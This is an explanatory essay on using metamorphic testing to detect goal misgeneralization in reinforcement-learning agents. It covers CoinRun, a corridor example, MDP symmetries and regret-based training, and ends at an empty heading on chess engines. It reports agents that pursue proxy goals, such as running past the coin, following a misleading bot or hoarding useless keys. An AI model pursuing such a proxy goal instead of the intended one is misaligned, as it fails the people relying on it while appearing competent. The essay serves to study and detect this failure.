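# Metamorphic relations as a test of the goals that learned agents pursue

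## Background: learned goals and tests without known answers

A metamorphic relation is a statement of how a system's correct output must change, or stay the same, when someone changes its input in a known way. Software testers use these relations to find faults in programs whose correct outputs they cannot look up. The same idea is relevant to machine learning, where training rewards an agent for what it does. Several goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, so a high score does not show which one the agent has learned. If a tester moves the thing the agent is supposed to pursue and the agent's behaviour does not change accordingly, the tester has some evidence of a different goal. The strength of that evidence depends on the logic of the relations, which comes from software testing, and on what it means for an agent to have a wrong goal.

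### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether each output is right. This requires a test oracle, which is any way of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, such as a table of known answers, a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person looking at the screen. In their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues model an oracle as a function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. They observe that researchers had made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on judging the outputs.

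Some programs have no usable oracle, meaning no practical way to tell whether their output is correct. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to them in her 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs". People often write a program because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to check its output against. For example, anyone can check that the route returned by a route planner exists, but confirming that no shorter route exists is impractical once the network is large.

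Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around this that reuses tests that reveal no error, which testers usually set aside. They took an input and its apparently correct output, and built new inputs whose outputs had to stand in a known relation to the first. One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returns (0, 0, 1/3), and substituting the solution into the equations confirms that it is right. Reordering the equations cannot change the solution, yet when the tester swaps the second and third, the program reports that no solution exists. The cause is a badly initialised variable in the step that picks which equation to work with next. Substitution gave the tester an oracle for the first output, but the faulty program passed that check, and the error appeared only in the second run.

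Researchers had checked programs against themselves before the 1998 report. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier tests of numerical programs against mathematical identities that link several runs, and fault-tolerant systems that ran a program on re-expressed forms of the same input. The 1998 report extended the idea from identities to relations of any kind.

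### A sine program, run twice

The usual illustration, which comes from later papers, is a program that computes sines. Segura and his co-authors ask whether −0.5365 is a correct output for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could tell without a second calculator. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a correct program must return the same number for 12 and π − 12, and a tester can check this without knowing what the number should be.

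*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives the sine example in degrees. A tester enters 57.3 and the program returns 0.8415. The tester then enters 122.7 (180 − 57.3) and the program returns 0.8402. The two results should be equal but differ in the third decimal place, so the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the correct sine of either angle.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing learned agents, write the general form compactly. For a program P and all inputs x and y,

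rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation rₒ. For the sine program, rᵢ is "y equals π − x" and rₒ is equality. The original input x is the source case, and the input y that the tester makes from it is the follow-up case. Once somebody has written down the relation, a computer can draw source cases at random, transform them into follow-up cases, run the program on both and check whether the outputs satisfy rₒ.

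In *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field twenty years on, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) define a metamorphic relation more broadly, as any necessary property of the target function that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. The relation between outputs need not be equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. The follow-up input may also depend on the first output. If a route planner returns a shortest path from a to b that passes through c, a tester can then request the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b, which must add up to the distance it gave for the whole trip. The fact that a sine always lies between −1 and 1 is useful for testing but is not a metamorphic relation, because a tester can check it on a single run.

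### What violations and passes prove

A relation is valid for the correct function f if rₒ(f(x), f(y)) is true whenever rᵢ(x, y) is true. Suppose a tester finds inputs x and y for which rᵢ holds, but the program's outputs P(x) and P(y) do not satisfy rₒ. Then at least one output is wrong, because the correct values f(x) and f(y) do satisfy rₒ.

A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one or whether both are. In the degree example, the sine of both angles is 0.8415 to four places, so the error was in the follow-up run, but the comparison alone could not show this. The inference also requires the relation to be true of f. Swapping start and destination leaves the shortest distance unchanged only where every road runs both ways, so Chen and colleagues restricted that test to undirected graphs. On a map with one-way streets, a correct program could violate the relation,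 and the tester would be wrong to count that as an error.

We can conclude much less from a pass than from a failure, because the relation is a necessary condition for correctness that many incorrect programs also meet. A program that prints 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, and so does one that returns twice the sine. A program that truncates to four decimal places instead of rounding would also pass. The sine of 12 is −0.53657 to five places, so the program would print −0.5365 for both 12 and π − 12, when the correctly rounded value is −0.5366.

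Barr and colleagues compare each test oracle with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. They call an oracle complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, and sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts. By these definitions, a valid metamorphic relation used as an oracle is complete, because it never rejects a correct pair of outputs, but usually unsound, because it accepts some incorrect pairs.

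In one experiment in their 2004 paper, for example, Chen and colleagues ran a faulty sine program on the five angles whose sines people know by heart: 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2. All five outputs were correct. But when they used the same angles as source cases for ten metamorphic relations, the program failed half of the fifty checks. The angle 0 led to two violations, π/6 to four, π/4 and π/3 to six each, and π/2 to seven. One relation failed at all five angles, sin x = sin(π − x) failed at two, and two other relations never failed.

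One of the two relations that never failed is sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Subtracting any of the five angles from π/2 gives another of the five, so every follow-up case used an input where the program was already right. A relation can find a fault only if its follow-up cases reach inputs where the fault matters, so this one had no chance to fail. With other source cases it could be valuable, since it rejects both the program that always prints 0 and the one that doubles the sine.

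Several relations together can come fairly close to an oracle in detecting faults. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites a study of six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program exposed at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle could detect. It also describes how other researchers found more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers with a single simple relation: deleting code that never runs on a given input should not change what the compiled program does on that input. However, passing every test does not prove that a program is correct, and for a learned agent it is even harder to know how many relations would be enough.

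### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting. Gross and colleagues use the example of an agent that learns to land a spaceship. At each step it receives an observation, such as its position, its angle and whether its legs touch the ground. It then chooses an action: fire the main engine, fire a side thruster, or do nothing. The environment, usually a simulator, moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, which is high when the ship lands on the target. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Training adjusts the policy over many runs so that its trajectories earn more reward.

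A tester can treat the policy much like the sine program. The input is a situation, such as the layout of a game level, and the output is the trajectory that the policy produces in it. The oracle problem takes a slightly different form here. The designers can often judge the outcome, because they can see whether the ship landed, but they have no list of the right actions for every state and no direct way to observe the policy's goal. The reward function shaped the policy during training, but it does not reveal that goal, because a policy that earned a high reward may have done so by pursuing something that merely correlated with the reward.

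### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined this failure and demonstrated it in trained agents. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a situation unlike its training because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The training reward function expresses the intended goal. The agent's behaviour instead fits a proxy goal, which led to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. In a capability failure, the agent also earns little reward in a new situation, but it no longer acts competently towards any goal and instead gets stuck, dies, or moves at random.

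"Appearing to pursue a goal" is a loose phrase, and Langosco and his co-authors tighten it by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. On one explanation, the trajectory came from an agent trying to maximise some reward function R. On the other, it came from a "device" d, a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand (the prior η):

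p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The agent fails at the intended task, but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a goalless rule does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate goal R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). The paper acknowledges that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. It applies the calculation only in a small grid world and judges its other agents by their observed behaviour.

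In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) broaden the definition to cover any learning system, including language models, and do not require the system to contain an internal representation of a goal. Its behaviour in the new setting need only amount to performing some other task well. But they also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Without this requirement, an agent that cannot do the intended task and purposefully pursues something easier would count as having the wrong goal. Shah and his co-authors would class this as a capability failure.

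Their main example shows both failures. Researchers trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order alongside an expert bot that always took the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent steered through the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly. It ended with a heavily negative score, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

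The reward function was not at fault in either case, so goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They regard both conditions as weak because most realistic tasks meet them, though neither guarantees the failure. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends on which goal is easier to learn with its network and training method, and proxies are often simpler than the intended goal or yield reward more frequently.

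### CoinRun

The best-known case is CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and nothing else is rewarded. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent, a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen, trained for 200 million time steps, by default on 100,000 levels.

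The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random accessible place in each level and changed nothing else about the game. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent's behaviour in the new levels fitted "go right". It also fitted other descriptions, such as "go to the wall", though a further experiment by the same team favoured "go right".

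They next trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin was placed at random during training. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and measured this on levels like those in training. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and measured this on levels with the coin placed at random. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. The original agent had trained on widely varied terrain, but this had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

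An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so a collected coin is weak evidence that the agent was after it. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see, and used the result as the baseline for a policy that ignores the coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than this baseline. It had mostly learned to go right, but seeing the coin apparently still had some effect on where it went.

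Shah and his co-authors ran their own variant. The companion website to their paper, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows videos of an agent trained with the coin only at the end of the level. It passes the coin, goes to the end, and stays there until time runs out, with no reward. A second agent, trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, went for the coin wherever the testers put it, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. The site labels the featured clips as cherry-picked, so they are better as illustration than as measurement, but it also links to randomly selected clips.

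The CoinRun study, along with similar results in other small games, was the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and his co-authors did not describe the experiment as a metamorphic test, but it is easy to restate as one. The source case is a level with the coin at the end, and the follow-up case is the same level with the coin somewhere else within reach. The output relation is that an agent that gets the coin in the first case must also get it in the second. Anyone can check whether the agent touched the coin, so there is an oracle for the outcome. The pair of runs adds a comparison between two situations that differ only in where the coin is. An agent violates the relation if it runs past the coin or if it falls into a pit on the way there, so the tester has to look at where the agent went to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

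## Which changes to a situation can tell the intended goal from a proxy

Moving the coin in CoinRun revealed the agent's proxy goal. A tester could also have produced follow-up cases by changing a level's background art, starting point or arrangement of pits. But if the coin had stayed at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right would still have collected it, and the tester would have learned nothing about its goal.

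A relation can expose a proxy goal only if a policy that pursues the proxy well would violate the relation on at least one pair of cases. This is the separation condition. To write it down, let x be a source case, t(x) the follow-up case that a transformation t makes from it, and π(x) the trajectory that policy π produces in x. The tester needs an output relation rₒ with two properties:

- Validity: if π pursues the intended goal well, rₒ(π(x), π(t(x))) is true for every source case x.
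- Separation: if π̃ pursues the proxy goal well, rₒ(π̃(x), π̃(t(x))) is false for at least one x.

A test based on an invalid relation would flag good agents. A valid relation that lacks separation raises no false alarms, but it can't detect the proxy, like the sine relation whose follow-up angles all fell where the faulty program happened to be right. Separation is relative to a particular proxy, so a relation that exposes one wrong goal may miss another. A tester can check for separation before running the trained agent by writing a simple policy that pursues the suspected proxy and seeing whether it violates the relation.

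### Three policies in a corridor

Consider a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode (a single run of the task). An episode without a coin ends after 20 steps. In training the coin is always in cell 9, and three different policies earn the full reward:

- go to the coin, which is the intended goal;
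- go to the right-hand end;
- go to whichever end is farther from the start.

All three walk from cell 2 to cell 9 in seven steps, so training on this level could not distinguish them, however long it lasted. The tester now makes five changes to the level, one at a time. The coin stays within reach each time, so the output relation from CoinRun still applies: an agent that gets the coin in the source case must also get it in the follow-up case.

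| Change | Start | Coin | Go to the coin | Go to the right end | Go to the farther end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the walls | 2 | 9 | pass | pass | pass |
| Start at 4 | 4 | 9 | pass | pass | pass |
| Move the coin to 6 | 2 | 6 | pass | pass, by accident | pass, by accident |
| Move the coin to 0 | 2 | 0 | pass | fail | fail |
| Mirror the corridor | 7 | 0 | pass | fail | pass |

Recolouring the walls reveals no difference between the three policies, because none of them depends on colour. Starting at cell 4 reveals no difference either, because the right-hand end, cell 9, is still farther away (five steps) than cell 0 (four steps). If the tester had chosen cell 5, cell 0 would have been the farther end, and the third policy would have moved away from the coin.

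With the coin in cell 6, both proxy policies step on it while heading for the right-hand end, which ends the episode. Their trajectories match the intended policy's exactly, so a better output relation would not have distinguished them. If the episode had continued after the coin, they would have walked on to cell 9, and the tester could have seen the difference. The invisible-coin baseline in CoinRun accounted for the same kind of accidental success.

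Accidents also weaken tests that move the coin at random. The coin can move to eight cells other than the agent's starting cell, and only two of them, cells 0 and 1, are to the agent's left. One random move therefore exposes the "right end" policy with probability 1/4, and ten independent moves expose it with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%. A tester who already suspects that policy can expose it with a single move to cell 0, which also exposes the "farther end" policy.

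Mirroring sends each cell i to cell 9 − i, so the agent starts at 7 and the coin is at 0. The "right end" policy walks two cells to the right and never gets the coin. The "farther end" policy goes left, because the left end is seven steps away and the right end is two, and it collects the coin, which is still at the farther end after mirroring.

The failures also help to tell one proxy from the other. An agent that fails when the coin moves to 0 but passes the mirror test behaves like the "farther end" policy, and one that fails both behaves like "right end". Langosco and colleagues similarly made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable to decide between "go right" and "go to the wall". In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, as a policy of moving right would.

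### Moving the goal or moving the proxy

In a goal-preserving relation, the transformation leaves the goal unchanged, so the outcome should stay the same. Recolouring the walls and changing the agent's starting position are examples. In a goal-moving relation, the transformation changes what or where the goal is, so the agent's behaviour should change to follow it. Moving the coin is the simplest example, and mirroring the corridor is another, because it puts the coin in a different cell.

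Many goal-preserving relations cannot detect proxies. A proxy goes unnoticed in training because it coincides with the goal, and the two still coincide after a change that leaves both in place. Such relations can still catch other faults. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025), a paper on agents that plan tasks in simulated rooms, includes the relation that changing furniture materials and lighting should not lead to a shorter plan. If it does, the original plan was longer than necessary. But an agent that takes an efficient route to the wrong object could pass this test.

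The same limitation applies to the nine relations that *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each relation either repeats the starting state or changes it slightly, and none moves the goal. The team evaluated the relations on agents whose networks it had deliberately damaged, which tests whether the relations detect broken skills.

In a small grid world from the paper by Langosco and colleagues, the two kinds of change reveal different faults. The source case is a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. A policy that has memorised the route gets stuck when the start moves. A policy that has learned to go to the goal's original location still succeeds when the start moves, but it goes to the old location when the goal moves.

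The corridor also shows that a relation's class does not determine whether it separates the goal from a proxy. Moving the coin to cell 6 is goal-moving and exposes nothing, while starting at cell 5 is goal-preserving and exposes the "farther end" policy. A tester can separate the two by moving the goal without the proxy, or by moving whatever the proxy depends on without moving the goal.

One environment built for the experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) suits the second method. A mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese lies on a dish, so "go to the dish" works as well as "go to the cheese". Suppose a tester moves only the dish in one of these levels, keeping a clear route to the cheese. The intended goal has not changed, so a mouse that has learned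 to go to the cheese should still reach it. A mouse that has learned to go to the dish will go there instead, and because touching the dish also ends the episode, it will not come across the cheese later.

In the similar "Keys and Chests" game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. A metamorphic test would add spare keys to a level without changing the chests. This change is a relaxation, meaning that it makes the level no harder, so a good agent should open the chests no later than before. The output relation would have to compare when the chests are opened, since an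 agent distracted by keys may still open them all.

### Symmetries of decision problems

The mirror relation seems obviously valid, and the theory of sequential decisions explains why. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of the tasks in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value, V*(s), in every state s.

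van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define a symmetry of an MDP as a pair of transformations, L on states and K on actions, that changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics:

R(s, a) = R(L[s], K[a])

p(s′ | s, a) = p(L[s′] | L[s], K[a])

K may depend on the state, though it does not in the corridor. The main illustration is a cart with a pole balanced on top. The correct response when the pole falls to the right is the mirror image of the correct response when it falls to the left.

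In the corridor, let the state be the pair (agent's cell, coin's cell). L sends (i, c) to (9 − i, 9 − c), and K swaps left and right. Stepping onto the coin earns 1 before and after the transformation, and a step right between two cells becomes a step left between their mirror images, so both equations hold. Therefore V*(s) = V*(L[s]), which means the best achievable return is the same in a level and its mirror image. Recolouring the walls is also a symmetry. If the state includes their colour, L changes the colour and K leaves the actions unchanged.

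The other three changes are not symmetries, because they change the best possible return. An agent that reaches the coin in d steps earns γᵈ⁻¹, since the first step carries no discount. The best return is γ⁶ in the source case and stays the same when the tester recolours or mirrors the corridor. It becomes γ⁴ with the start at 4, γ³ with the coin at 6, and γ with the coin at 0. For a symmetry, the tester can therefore require an optimal agent to earn an equal return without calculating that return. For the other changes, the tester has to work out the new shortest distance or use a weaker requirement, such as that the agent gets the coin at all.

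Symmetries are a special case of MDP homomorphisms, which map one decision problem onto a smaller one by merging equivalent state-action pairs. For the corridor, the smaller problem would keep one copy of each mirrored pair. An optimal policy for the smaller problem can be "lifted" to the original by translating its choices back. Ravindran and Barto proved in 2001 that the lifted policy is optimal in the original problem, and *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates this central theorem. More recent work has shown that any policy for the smaller problem, optimal or not, has the same value as its lifted version in the original.

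Ordinary training does not make an agent respect these equivalences. As *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a standard method that keeps a table of states treats two symmetric states as unrelated, even when relabelling makes them identical. An agent that has practised only with the coin on the right may therefore do anything in the mirrored corridor, and if it fails there, it may simply lack the skill.

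Symmetry also explains why the "farther end" policy passed the mirror test. A policy is equivariant under the mirror if mirroring the situation always mirrors the action it chooses. Such a policy produces mirrored trajectories, which earn the same intended reward. If it gets the coin in the source case, it must also get it in the follow-up case, whatever goal it is pursuing. The "farther end" policy is equivariant (provided the state records where the agent started), but the "right end" policy is not. A symmetry of the intended task can therefore expose a proxy only if the proxy does not share it.

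Van der Pol and colleagues designed neural networks that are equivariant by construction, and these learned faster than ordinary networks on the cart and pole, a grid world and the video game Pong. An agent with such a network could not learn "go to the right end" in the corridor, because if it went right in the original, the design would force it to go left in the mirror image. It could still learn "go to the farther end", and no mirror test would reveal that.

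### Comparing outcomes rather than single actions

The equality V*(s) = V*(L[s]) concerns values. If a tester instead checks actions, by requiring the agent to make the mirrored move in the mirrored state, an optimal policy can fail the test when several actions are equally good. Checking actions works in the corridor because there is only one shortest way to the coin.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a square room without obstacles, and the coin is in the top-right corner. Reflecting the room across the diagonal between them swaps "right" and "up" but leaves the room unchanged. An action-level relation would require the agent to choose "up" in the reflected room wherever it chose "right" in the original. Because the two rooms are identical, a policy that always goes right first violates this relation, even though it reaches the coin by a shortest path. Only a policy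 that chose the two actions with equal probability could satisfy it.

van der Pol and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they lift a policy from the small problem to the original. Several original actions can correspond to one action in the small problem, and they choose to divide the probability equally among them:

π↑(a | s) = π̄(ā | σ(s)) / n

Here σ(s) and ā are the small problem's versions of state s and action a, π̄ is the policy for the small problem, and n is the number of actions in s that correspond to ā. Other lifted policies also exist. The theory thus guarantees that symmetric states have equal optimal values, but it does not specify one action that every optimal policy must take.

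Some published relations do compare actions. One defined by Li and colleagues requires an agent with a fixed set of actions to choose exactly the same action after a tiny change (at most 0.02) in its starting state. But a good policy has to switch from one action to another somewhere, so the relation can raise a false alarm when the starting state is close to that switching point. Their other relations compare sequences of states or rewards and allow a margin. The team set the margins so that the original agent never violated the relations, assuming that this agent was correct. If it was pursuing a proxy goal, the margins would have been set to allow the resulting behavior.

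*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents built on language models and judges them by outcomes. If two descriptions of a task should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, the agent may reach it through any actions and give any response along the way. An outcome can include more than success or failure. For a corridor or maze, it might include the agent's final cell, the objects it touched and the number of steps it took, which help to show where it was heading.

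### Levels that distinguish a proxy

The separation condition concerns pairs of cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify single levels (particular layouts of an environment) in a closely related way. R denotes the intended goal, R̃ the proxy, and Vᴿ(π; θ) the expected return of policy π in level θ when the reward is R.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. For C ≥ 0, a level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. When C is 0, every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes.

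By these definitions, a test cannot expose a proxy if its source case and follow-up case are both non-distinguishing. A policy that is optimal for the proxy in both cases is then also optimal for the intended goal in both, so it satisfies every relation that is valid for optimal policies. Source cases usually resemble training levels, where the goal and proxy coincide, so in practice the transformation has to produce a distinguishing level.

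In the maze used as the paper's main example, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and the proxy is "go to the corner". Every level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, regardless of the wall layout or where the mouse starts. A tester could compare any number of such levels in pairs without detecting that a mouse had learned to go to the corner.

A distinguishing level is necessary for the test but may not be sufficient. With the corridor's coin in cell 6, no policy can reach cell 9, because reaching the coin ends the episode first. If the proxy rewards reaching cell 9, every policy earns nothing and is therefore optimal for the proxy, including one that stands still and misses the coin. This makes the level distinguishing by definition, but an agent that keeps walking right still reaches the coin and passes the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly"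 distinguishing because some policies that are optimal for the proxy do badly in them, but a given one may not.

The mouse must also be able to reach the cheese for the test to be valid. Each cell in the paper's mazes has a 25% chance of containing a wall. About 18% of the levels with the cheese in the corner had no route to it, as did about 7% of those with the cheese placed at random. A tester who moves the cheese without checking for a route will sometimes make the task impossible and wrongly count the result as the mouse's failure.

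### Training that seeks out distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this classification to ask which training methods prevent goal misgeneralization. They define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which a proportion α of training levels and a larger proportion β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

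Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops at a policy within a small margin ε of the best. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. In deployment, the policy can then fall more than βC short of the best average return. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often training will lead to it.

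The alternative that the paper examines is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets:

Gᴿ(π; θ) = max over π′ of Vᴿ(π′; θ) − Vᴿ(π; θ)

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can choose levels where the coin is not at the right end. In the corridor with the coin at 0, the "right end" policy earns 0 and the best policy earns γ, so the regret is γ. A policy that sees the whole level could be optimal in every level, so the lowest attainable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels, including those it meets in deployment. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of the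 level.

The experiments used three grid worlds: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With standard training, agents in the corner maze and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods were usually more robust, and in the corner maze all of them generalised correctly at 1%. The most flexible adversary succeeded at every proportion above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000, when it could calculate the regret exactly. With a cruder estimate of regret, the same adversary did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

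That adversary works partly by editing levels, and a further experiment on its edits is close to a training version of the corridor table. In the main corner-maze experiments, the adversary could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but it could not move the cheese. These edits never turn a corner level into a distinguishing one, and the agents misgeneralized when the training set contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers also let the adversary put the cheese in a random place, it created distinguishing levels itself, and the agents learned the intended goal even when the original set had none.

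The same paper also includes a test much like a goal-moving metamorphic test. To see where trained mice failed, the team made 122 levels that had the same walls and starting point and differed only in the position of the cheese, then mapped each agent's average return by position. More advanced methods and larger proportions of distinguishing levels generally produced agents that succeeded at more positions, though some agents still failed at certain positions. A tester could treat the level with the cheese in the corner as the source case and the others as follow-up cases.

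The researchers did not call this metamorphic testing, and no published study appears to have applied metamorphic testing by name to goal misgeneralization. Gross and colleagues built a tool for metamorphic testing of learned policies and cite three other such studies from 2022 and 2023. Li and colleagues published another in 2025. The experiments that separate goals from proxies have so far come from a different line of research, which compares average performance on training and test levels more often than it compares matched pairs.

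### Choosing which proxies to separate

To meet the separation condition, a tester has to guess what the agent might have learned instead of the intended goal. Location is an obvious candidate whenever the goal has always been in one place. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice on mazes with the cheese placed randomly inside a region at the upper right, and varied the size of the region. As the region grew, the mice did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. If a tester moves the cheese only a cell or two, a mouse that relies on location may therefore still find it and pass the test.

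Changing how objects look is another candidate, but it is harder to tell whether the resulting relation is valid. The same team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either lines or yellow things, so whether this is a failure depends on which the designers wanted. Until they decide, no valid relation can specify which object the agent should choose.

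Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, either in one stage or in two stages with a different object in each. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. The 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training, made 276 pairs, and every agent faced each pair 100 times.

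Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the preference for yellow in the earlier experiment. A tester therefore cannot assume that the same feature will dominate in every agent, and needs follow-up cases that separate each feature from the others. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

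How prominently a feature appears in the agent's observations may also matter. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish maze, the agent normally saw the dish's position in six layers of its input and the cheese's in only one. When the researchers reduced the dish to one layer, even standard training was somewhat robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding layers made agents much more likely to go for the dish.

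Proxies can also come from earlier training. Brown and Young found that agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target did not share them. This suggests a goal-preserving test for any agent trained in more than one stage. The tester adds the old target to a level, away from the route to the new one, and checks that the agent still goes to the new one.

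## Results from classifiers, game engines and language models

Most metamorphic testing of learned systems has been done on systems that return one answer per input, such as a label, score or probability. Research on these systems provides most of the evidence on how many faults metamorphic relations find, how often they raise false alarms, and how a system can answer consistently and still be wrong.

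### Classifiers, road scenes and short texts

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new items. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy and colleagues, 2008) describes changes to a learning program's data that affect its output in ways a tester can predict. *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) lists six of them: reordering the data, reversing it, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, removing some data, and adding more. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, gives a new item the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Doubling every number doubles every distance, so the same examples remain closest and the label should not change. Testing such relations exposed bugs in machine-learning tools.

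Xie and colleagues took up the approach in 2011. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, credits them with distinguishing between necessary and expected properties of an algorithm. A program that violates a necessary property has faulty code. If it violates an expected property, the code may implement the algorithm correctly, but the algorithm doesn't do what the user expects. Expected properties are closer to the problem of goals, because a training program without bugs can still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

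Two tools from 2018, DeepTest and DeepRoad, applied metamorphic relations to neural networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image. They added rain, fog or snow to a road scene and checked that the angle stayed roughly the same. Each found thousands of violations. The best-known early example for text is CheckList, which exposed basic failures in commercial language software. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a pioneer of behavioural testing. CheckList's invariance tests make changes to a text that should not affect the answer, and its directional tests make changes that should shift the answer in a known direction. For instance, adding a complaint to a restaurant review should not make a program rate the review as more positive.

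### Chess engines that outplay their testers

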